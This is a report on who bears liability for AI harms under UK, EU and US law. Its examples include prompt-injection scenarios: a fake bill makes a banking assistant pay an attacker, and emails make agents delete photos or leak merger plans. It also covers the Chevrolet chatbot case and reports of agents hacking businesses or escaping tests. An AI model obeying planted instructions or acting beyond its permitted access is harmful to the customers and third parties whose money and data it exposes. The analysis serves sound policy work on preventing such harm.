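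The Duty does not require equal prices either, so the bank may try to show that the difference reflects risk. If the two groups cost the same to serve and borrowers who default repay nothing, lending to newcomers at 16% earns the same return as lending to others at 11% only when about 8.1% of newcomers default. That would be 81 of the 1,000 newcomers, but only 40 defaulted. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

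The bank would then need to change the model or its pricing, perhaps by using rent payments or credit records from abroad, and check that the gap closes. It should also consider compensation. The 960 newcomers who repaid each paid £250 more than they would have at 11%, or £240,000 in total. The bank should record who found the gap, when the responsible manager learned of it and what the manager did next, because it would be in a much worse position if it had known about the gap and delayed acting than if it had just found out.

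The bank never learns how the people it refuses would have done, just as an employer doesn't with rejected job applicants. To run a similar check on refusals, the bank would have to lend to a sample of people just below its cut-off.

Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests that the Duty could push firms to ensure AI does not discriminate against vulnerable customers or those with protected characteristics. The Equality Act 2010 already bars lenders from unjustified practices that put people of a particular race or nationality at a disadvantage, and customers can sue under it. The Duty mainly adds a requirement that lenders look for the problem themselves, so a newcomer doesn't have to find out what other customers pay.

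### A banking assistant that obeys a stranger

Now suppose the same bank offers an assistant that reads customers' emailed bills and pays them. An attacker sends out a fake bill with hidden instructions, and the assistant pays the attacker £900 from each of 40 customers' accounts. The other 99.98% of the assistant's 200,000 users are unaffected.

Comparing groups of customers would not reveal this. The bank needs fraud alerts, complaints that reach someone who understands the assistant, and logs linking each payment to the documents the assistant had read. When it finds the first case, it has to search for every other customer who received the same bill, including those whose assistant has not opened it yet. It probably also has to suspend payments to new recipients while it searches.

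The bank could hardly call the harm unforeseeable after the public warnings about prompt injection. The FCA's guidance on the Duty also gives scams that succeed because of a firm's inadequate systems as an example of foreseeable harm. But since no defence stops every attack, a successful one would not prove a breach. The bank would have to show why its precautions were reasonable, including what attacks it had tested and why the assistant could pay a stranger without asking the customer. The lack of confirmation would be the hardest to justify, because requiring it for new recipients would cost the bank little. The responsible senior manager should also expect to be asked about it, since someone approved letting the assistant make such payments.

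To put things right, the bank would need to refund the £36,000, warn the customers and fix the assistant. For the refund, other rules may matter more than the Duty. British law generally makes a bank refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, even if the bank was careful. Since October 2024, banks also have to reimburse most people tricked by fraudsters into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. Neither rule quite fits a customer who authorised an assistant that then followed someone else's instructions, and Mills notes that payment rules assume a human approves each payment. A customer would probably get the money back under one of the rules, but the bank and the customer could disagree about which one applies.

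This comes close to strict liability, but it does not protect a customer whose assistant leaks account details without moving money. That customer would have to rely on data protection law and a complaint under the Duty.

### Evidence on how well the Duty works

One of the clearest successes of this kind of regulation involved GAP insurance, which covers the difference between what an owner paid for a car and what an ordinary insurer pays if it is written off. The FCA found that only 6% of the premiums went on claims, while some firms paid up to 70% in commission to car dealers and other sellers. In early 2024, firms with about 80% of the market agreed to stop selling GAP insurance until they could offer better value. They agreed without being fined, which is one reason counting fines is a poor way to judge the Duty. The fair-value rules for insurance are older than the Duty but work in much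 the same way.

The FCA had a simple number in that case and could require firms to supply it, but its reviews suggest that firms often lack good numbers of their own. In June 2024, it reported that some large insurers focused more on monitoring whether they had completed their processes than on what happened to customers, and that many needed to do more to compare groups of customers. In December, its review of firms' first annual board reports found similar weaknesses in the data behind some of them. A firm that doesn't compare groups would miss the overcharged newcomers, whether a model or a person had set the price.

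Firms mostly support the Duty but are unsure what it requires of AI. Mills, who drew on 140 written submissions, reports that no firm wanted to change the accountability model for senior managers. Respondents did want clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps when an AI system acts largely on its own, and on how to show good outcomes when a service changes constantly for each customer. The FCA commissioned the review from one of the Duty's architects, so its favourable verdict on the Duty deserves some caution, but its account of the uncertainty is more convincing for the same reason.

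The October paper has not settled the matter. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which includes an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as intended to help firms apply the existing rules. But David Rundle, a partner at another law firm, BCLP, thinks it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

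### Two parliamentary reports and the replies

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see" approach, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to provide practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection and senior managers' accountability apply to AI. It also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would put their services to the financial sector under direct supervision.

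Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) sets out the replies, published in April. The Treasury said firms must already manage technology risks and that it expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026. The Bank rejected the "wait-and-see" label. The FCA pointed to its work with firms and its 2024 explanation of how the Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI. In its July response to the Mills Review, the FCA called its reliance on those two regimes "critical" to keeping up with the technology.

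The GAP case shows that general rules can work when the regulator demands data and acts on it. But a firm deciding whether to let an assistant make payments needs to know roughly what the FCA would accept, and the October and November papers came more than three years after the Duty took effect. The FCA is in effect moving from principles to specifics, as Schuett and colleagues recommend, but this works only if it supervises firms closely in the meantime.

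In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities for AI, but none is dedicated to it. The committee says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks or prevent harm. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and responsibility placed on those best able to prevent harm.

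The Duty fits this description fairly well. In both examples above, the bank answers to the FCA, while the company that built the model usually does not. This seems reasonable for the hijacked assistant, since the bank chose what the assistant could do. It is harder to defend when a small lender buys a credit model it cannot inspect. The lender can stop using the model but can't repair it, and its contract may leave it with the cost. As Mills notes, the powers over critical third parties cover only systemic problems, such as a failure that disrupts many banks at once. Designating large suppliers would therefore help only in part, since those powers would not cover a biased credit model at one lender.

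Some financial services also have no regulated deployer. About 26% of people in Mills's consumer research trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realise that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. Mills recommended that the FCA review this gap within three to six months.

The government does not appear to have replied to the human rights committee yet. In March, before the committee's report, the minister Baroness Lloyd said the government was committed to building human rights protections into AI regulation and that the UK already complied with its obligations. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026) reproduces her answer.

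Technology companies object to extending the Duty beyond finance. *Response to Call for Input*, from CCIA, a trade association whose members include AI developers, argues that such frameworks are "necessarily burdensome" and may slow innovation that would improve outcomes for consumers. CCIA wants liability for misuse of an AI tool to fall on the person who misused it. In the case of the hijacked assistant, that person is the attacker, whom the 40 customers are unlikely to find.

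## The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's new product liability law applies first to the developer, whereas Britain's Consumer Duty applies to the bank. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. But the law compensates only a few kinds of loss, so it covers harm from some prompt injections and almost none of the harm from biased hiring or lending tools.

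The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date a day earlier than first planned.

### Software as a product and the test for a defect

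Software, including AI systems, is a product under the new directive, whether it runs on the buyer's device or the seller's servers. Information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover bad advice in an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is information or a malfunction. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds a free model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects.

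The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. Only people can claim, not companies.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires, whatever the developer was trying to achieve. A court must consider foreseeable use, including some careless use, as well as the product's ability to learn after sale and any safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A security vulnerability can make a product defective. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, and releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective.

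The European Union's rules impose strict liability, but the developer doesn't pay for every harm its product causes, because the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective. If the complaint is about the design, a court will probably ask whether a safer design was practical, much as it would in a negligence case.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be hopeless for software on someone else's servers, so the directive helps in several ways:

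- If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents. Courts can restrict who sees trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
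- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The defendant can rebut each presumption.

These rules would have given some help to the applicants in *Mobley*, who have struggled to get data. But a defendant has to disclose only what is at its disposal, so a vendor could still argue, as Workday did, that the records belong to its customers. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that in many member states legal privilege does not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A developer that runs its security tests through its own legal department may therefore have to disclose those tests.

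### Updates and modifications

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, which includes software it can still update. A software developer is therefore liable for defects that its updates introduce and for harmful behaviour that the system learns after sale. It is also liable for damage caused by its failure to supply a necessary security update, although the directive does not otherwise oblige it to supply updates. Claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

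A deployer usually owes nothing under the directive. It becomes a manufacturer if it sells the system under its own name, or if it substantially modifies the system outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it does both of the following:

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
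2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Suppose a pharmacy chain further trains a general-purpose model on its own records and uses it to recommend doses. If the developer's risk assessment did not cover dosing, the chain has probably become a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product it did not change, but that may be hard to prove after further training. A deployer that only chooses a cut-off score or writes instructions for the model would probably not become a manufacturer.

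The directive defines a developer's control to include modifications that the developer authorises. A developer that sells further training as a service may therefore remain liable for the modifications its customers make, to the extent that it authorised them.

If several companies are liable under the EU directive, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Under Colorado's new act, the victim may lose the share of damages owed by a bankrupt vendor. The EU directive also stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe the victim.

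### Which countries have adopted it

A directive works through national laws, which the member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since met the deadline. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that its new law applies from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. If a country is late, a victim can't sue a private company under the directive itself and has to use the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

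The national laws will also differ in some respects. Finland and Sweden, for example, propose to make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

### A prompt injection that deletes family photos

Suppose a woman in Germany buys an AI agent in 2027 to tidy her email and cloud storage. Hidden instructions in a stranger's email cause the agent to permanently delete a folder of 12,000 family photos. A recovery firm restores 9,000 of them for €700.

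The developer's best argument is that no known defence stops every attack, so nobody is entitled to expect one. A court could accept this and still find the agent defective, because the test applies to the whole product. The agent read messages from strangers and could permanently delete files without asking. The developer could have required confirmation, or kept deleted files for 30 days, at little expense. The developer could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but this defence looks weak after years of public warnings about prompt injection.

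She would still need evidence of what happened, but the rules on disclosure should get her the logs.

If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the developer still owes the victim the full amount. The directive's example is a third party exploiting a security vulnerability. The developer can try to recover the money from the attacker. A court can reduce the award if the victim was negligent, for instance by failing to install a security update.

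Her claim would be small, however. She can recover the full €700 because, as Januschewsky notes, the old €500 deductible for property damage has gone. She may get nothing for the 3,000 photos that nobody could restore, because she can claim for sentimental loss only if national law allows it. Few people would sue over €700. But if the same email deleted the files of 5,000 customers with similar losses, the total would be €3.5 million, and a consumer organisation might sue on their behalf.

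Small changes to the facts would take the case outside the directive:

| What the hijacked agent did | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deleted family photos | Yes |
| Deleted a freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer used them for work |
| Leaked private messages | No, but data protection law may apply |
| Paid €900 to the attacker | No, because the loss is purely financial |
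| Turned off the heating, so that pipes froze and burst | Yes, for the damage to the home |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. A theft of business files through EchoLeak would have fallen outside the directive because the victims would have been companies, the data was for professional use, and the flaw leaked data without destroying it. The directive's rules on attackers and evidence suit prompt injection well, but the directive does not cover leaks or fraudulent payments, which are among the most obvious things an attacker would want.

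### A biased rejection

The hiring tool described earlier passes 180 of 600 men and 72 of 400 women. One of the rejected women would have earned €6,000 a year more in the new job. Under the directive, she cannot claim compensation for the lost pay, because it is a purely financial loss, or for the discrimination itself.

If the rejection made her clinically depressed, the depression would count as a personal injury. She could in principle claim under the directive for treatment and for income she lost because she was ill, but still not for wages she lost because the tool rejected her. She would have to show that the hiring tool was unsafe and that it caused her depression, which would be difficult.

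Bias that leads to physical harm is easier to fit within the directive. Suppose a tool like the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied fails to select a seriously ill Black patient for extra care, and the patient then has a stroke. A court could find the tool defective if it systematically underestimates how ill Black patients are. But causation would be hard to prove if the extra care would have prevented only one stroke in five. Of 500 such patients who had strokes, 100 would have avoided them with the extra care, but each of the 500 would struggle to show that the bias was the likely cause.

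The rejected applicant does have a claim under EU equality law, which has its own version of disparate impact. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But she would have to find those facts herself, and the claim would normally be against the employer, not the developer.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of this gap. It dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence, under national law, so it could have covered any loss that national law covers. The Commission gave discrimination in hiring as an example.

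The proposed AI Liability Directive had two main tools, which Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) summarise in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*. Claimants who suspected that a high-risk AI system had caused damage could have obtained evidence from its provider. Courts would also have presumed that the provider's fault caused the system's harmful output. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024), in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, explain that the provider could have rebutted this presumption, and that the fault might be a violation of the EU's AI Act.

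The presumption could have greatly helped the rejected applicant. If the tool had passed women at the same rate as men, 120 would have gone through instead of 72. About 48 of the 328 rejected women, or one in seven, therefore missed out on an interview because of the bias, and none of them can tell whether she was one of the 48. Under the proposal, the applicant would first have had to show fault, perhaps that the developer never checked its training data for bias, and that this fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The developer would then have had to show that the fault made no difference to her, for example by rescoring her application with a corrected model.

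The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant. Both explanations may be true.

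In the same debate, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer would be liable. The comparison is a good argument for Europe's existing directive, since an exploding charger injures people and damages property, but it doesn't show why liability should extend to discrimination. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, made the stronger point in an interview that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

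Van Sparrentak also wants a liability act to cover testing and development. The product liability directive exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a company's internal test. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI governance, lists another centre-right member, Germany's Axel Voss, among those who see gaps in the existing rules (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

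### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and manage AI. Its main duties on bias and security apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for credit scoring:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Developer | Check training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them |
| Developer | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour |
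| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
| Deployer | If the system appears to put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities |
| Some deployers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |

The last duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers do not have to make this assessment.

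Most of these duties are management-based. The accuracy and security duties specify a result, but "appropriate" is a loose standard, and the act sets no maximum gap between groups or success rate for attacks. The act still requires more of employers than New York City's law does, because an employer that finds evidence of discrimination may have to stop using the tool. An office assistant like Copilot is not normally high-risk, so the security duty in the table would not have applied to EchoLeak.

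Most of this is not yet in force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the July 2026 amendments delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring and credit tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce separate rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

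When the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk requirements in November 2025, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan (Euronews, 2025). The delay also affects product liability. A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement, but the court cannot base that presumption on the high-risk requirements until they apply.

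One of the July amendments should help companies measure bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Comparisons between groups often require details such as race or health, and European data protection law otherwise restricts their use.

### Whether liability should be the main instrument

While legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, Kretschmer and colleagues argued for regulating AI mainly through liability. They thought the act's approach, which worked backwards from a vast range of possible harms to precautions against them, was unsuited to such a versatile technology. They proposed replacing its high-risk rules with a joint duty on developers and deployers of continuously updated systems to correct unlawful results quickly. Developers would not be able to pass this duty on to their customers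 by contract.

Their criticisms of the draft were partly right. The draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which no large dataset is. The final act requires data to be sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They also doubted that human oversight would work, because people can check only a sample of a system's outputs. If one output in 10,000 is harmful and a reviewer reads 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one harmful output is about 10%. The hospital study found that reviewing every case may not help much either.

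They would divide liability as follows:

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's strategy, such as data going out of date | Developer | Developer |
| Someone's strategy, such as an attack | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

For example, if a country changes its number plates, the developer of a car park's plate reader should update it, but if a driver uses a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. For a chatbot that learns from its users, both the developer and the operator should be liable for attacks.

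Joint liability makes sense for prompt injection because both the developer and the deployer can help prevent it. The product liability directive is weaker here because it does not hold a deployer liable for carelessly giving an unmodified agent access to customers' files. But Kretschmer and colleagues' rule for systems deployed once would make the deployer pay for attacks on software it cannot repair, and give the developer less reason to secure that software.

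Kretschmer and colleagues' proposal works less well for bias. A duty to correct unlawful results has no effect until someone notices them. Rejected applicants can rarely tell that a result was unlawful, whereas someone whose photos have disappeared at least knows that something went wrong. Monitoring duties like those in the AI Act are therefore more useful for bias than Kretschmer and colleagues acknowledge.

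They also call their approach "input-based" because they expect it to make companies keep track of their data, although liability would depend on harmful outcomes. A developer could escape liability only if it had disclosed enough about its inputs. Such disclosure might not have revealed the bias in the hospital program, because predicting cost from insurance claims was normal in the industry.

### Whether tests before release can guarantee safety

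Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, object to AI regulation's reliance on tests before release. Engineers understand the forces in a car crash well enough to predict that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a good test score does not guarantee good behaviour in use.

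To demonstrate this, they took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, with small changes such as different capitalization or introductory phrases. They gave these prompts to 11 open models and had another model judge the 35,200 responses. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%.

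The experiment used fairly small models and tested whether they refused harmful requests, not whether they resisted prompt injection or treated groups equally. It shows that a score based on one wording is unreliable, which a regulator could partly fix by testing many wordings. But no list of wordings covers everything users and attackers will try, and the adaptive attacks that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran are better evidence of that.

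The argument is strongest against a certificate that would end the developer's responsibility. The product liability directive creates no such certificate, because a court can find a product defective even if it passed every test. The AI Act also requires developers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems after release.

Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses. They do not propose liability as the remedy. Audits that compared results between groups could catch bias that human reviewers miss. The AI Act does not explicitly require an employer to make that comparison, even after December 2027.

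## US proposals to make AI companies liable for their agents

In autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked other businesses and government websites, politicians in Washington began to argue about who should pay for such harm. The Trump administration thinks existing law is enough. Two proposals in Congress would make developers pay more often, and one would do so even if the developer had been careful.

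### The White House position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also takes an outcome-based position, arguing that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) likewise argues for liability because it gives companies a financial reason to test a system before release.

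The administration has also asked AI companies to do things that liability law does not require. On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not specify the consequences of failing to do so, according to Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). On 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told a Senate subcommittee that no law requires AI companies to report hacks or exploitation of their most advanced models, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026).

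Relying on existing liability is harder to defend when the harm is bias. Disparate impact is the main doctrine that makes American companies liable for unintended discrimination, and the same administration has told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it.

### Gaps in existing law

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a server while doing an ordinary task, its developer and user may not have intended the break-in. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that nobody might be responsible under current law when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. The act also expressly rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

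State tort law fills part of the gap. Ohm told the senators that it is flexible enough to apply to new technology, and that the Federal Trade Commission could also act against unfair or deceptive practices. But American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for financial losses that don't involve injury or property damage. If a hijacked agent leaks a trade secret or pays a fake invoice, the victim may be unable to sue the developer for negligence.

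Strict liability for defective products may not help either. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on harm from agents, Haykel (2025) explains that US courts have typically treated software as a service, not a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025 but Congress has not passed, would classify AI systems as products, as the European Union's directive does. The bill would allow four kinds of claim: two for negligence, one for breach of warranty and one for strict liability (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025).

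It is also unclear how responsibility divides between the developer and the user. Haykel describes a December 2023 prompt injection in which people got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1. The chatbot was ChatGPT with very little customisation. OpenAI had built a model that people could easily talk out of its task, and the dealer had given it to the public with few restrictions, so each could plausibly have blamed the other. Eastland reports that courts have few precedents for deciding who should pay or how careful a developer has to be.

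### The CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. According to Stanciuc, the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

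Six days earlier, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable for recklessness, which in law usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could bring cases, as could the US attorney general.

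| | CLAIM Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers | Developers and operators |
| For what | Harm that an agent causes | Damage or loss from an agent's hacking |
| Standard for developers | Strict liability | Close to negligence |
| Standard for operators | Aimed at developers | Recklessness |
| Is reasonable care a defence for developers? | No | Yes |
| Status | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 | Announced 1 October 2026 |

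Hawley had said beforehand that the Senate bill would cover "reckless design", but its phrase "should have known" describes negligence. Murphy said that executives could go to jail. Prison for negligence alone is unusual in American law, so companies will probably oppose "should have known" most strongly.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Senate bill as introduced, but Hawley's press release says only that he and Murphy announced it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced.

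### How the proposals would apply to prompt injection and bias

Suppose a consultancy uses an agent that reads incoming email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent sends back a client's merger plans. The deal collapses and the client loses $2 million.

The Senate bill probably wouldn't cover this case, because it targets agents that hack and this agent only opened files it had permission to open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is entitled to see information does not break the hacking law by using it for an improper purpose. The attacker may have committed a crime, but neither the developer nor the consultancy would have hacked anything. If the hidden instructions had made the agent break into the client's server instead, the developer could be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards, and the consultancy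 if it had been reckless.

The client would have a better chance under the CLAIM Act, because it is a third party and the developer could be liable even if it had been careful. The client would still need the final text to cover purely financial losses. The developer would also argue that the attacker caused the loss. American courts often reject this argument when the crime was foreseeable, as prompt injection now is, but Congress could settle the point by adding a sentence to the bill. If the consultancy bought the agent from the developer, it would be in a weaker position than its client, because its contract with the developer might decide who pays.

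The consultancy decided that the agent could read email from strangers, open confidential files and send messages outside the company. If only the developer had to pay for a leak, the consultancy would have less reason to restrict any of this. Letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless deployer would give both of them a reason to prevent the leak.

Neither proposal is well suited to dealing with bias. A tool that scores résumés does not hack anything, and it is barely an agent, because it only produces scores. If an agent rejected applicants by itself, a rejected woman might try to sue under the CLAIM Act, but she would have to persuade a court that losing the chance of an interview counts as harm. A disparate impact claim would be more likely to succeed.

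### Four conditions for choosing liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, because it makes them act on what they know. Companies usually do understand the risk of prompt injection better. The developer knows how often attacks succeed in tests, the deployer knows what the agent can access, and both can change within weeks. Companies know less about bias relative to a regulator. An employer knows which skills a job requires, but a regulator can easily specify a comparison between groups, and an employer that never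 makes that comparison doesn't know how its own results differ between them.

A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of liability weakens when the possible harm exceeds its assets. The largest developers could pay for most losses from prompt injection, but one successful attack might bankrupt a start-up that sells an agent built on someone else's model. Individual bias claims are often small enough for a large employer to pay, but a small software vendor could not compensate everyone its tool had wrongly rejected.

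Liability also deters companies less when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because each loses little, the harm takes years to appear, or nobody can trace it. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil argues that harm from AI will probably be concentrated and traceable enough for liability to work. That seems right for an agent that empties a bank account or deletes a database. It is less convincing for a leak that nobody notices, and it is wrong for most hiring bias, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision, which is rarely enough to reveal bias.

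Liability costs less than regulation for rare events such as a serious prompt injection, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators also have to check companies that never cause harm. This is especially true for agents, since a regulator would have to test every new version of each one. Bias can affect thousands of decisions a year, and lawsuits over it, like *Mobley*, are slow and expensive. Calculating selection rates from an employer's records once a year would cost far less.

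Judged by these conditions, Bessent and Sacks's case is weak for bias but reasonable for prompt injection, except when leaks go unnoticed or companies can't pay.

### A safeguard that a small company would not buy

Suppose a developer sells an agent that has a 10% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss through prompt injection. A safeguard that costs $0.5 million a year would reduce the chance to 2%. If victims always sue and win, the yearly averages are:

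| | Without the safeguard | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to victims | $2.0 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected payments by a company that can pay in full | $2.0 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected payments by a company with $3 million to lose | $0.3 million | $0.06 million | $0.24 million |

The safeguard prevents harm worth more than three times its cost. The rich company buys it, but the small one does not, because it would spend $0.5 million to save $0.24 million. Any company with less than $6.25 million to lose would make the same choice, since 8% of $6.25 million is $0.5 million.

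A low chance of being successfully sued has a similar effect on rich companies. If victims discover the cause and win only a quarter of the time, the safeguard would save even the richest developer just $0.4 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. The safeguard pays for itself only if victims succeed more than about 31% of the time. Victims of a prompt injection that moves money might succeed that often, but victims of one that quietly copies files might not.

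### Strict liability and negligence

A court applying negligence law would weigh the safeguard's $0.5 million cost against the $1.6 million of harm it prevents, and would probably find a developer careless for not buying it. A company that can pay damages in full would therefore buy the safeguard under either negligence or strict liability. The remaining 2% risk, an expected $0.4 million of harm a year, falls on victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

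The best argument for strict liability is that it would give developers a reason to reduce that remaining risk. Suppose research could produce a defence that cuts the chance of a loss from 2% to 0.5%, which would prevent another $0.3 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, the developer would save that money, so it has a reason to fund the research. Under negligence, it would gain little, because a court will rarely call a company careless for lacking a defence that nobody had invented. This matters a great deal for prompt injection, because all the known defences are incomplete.

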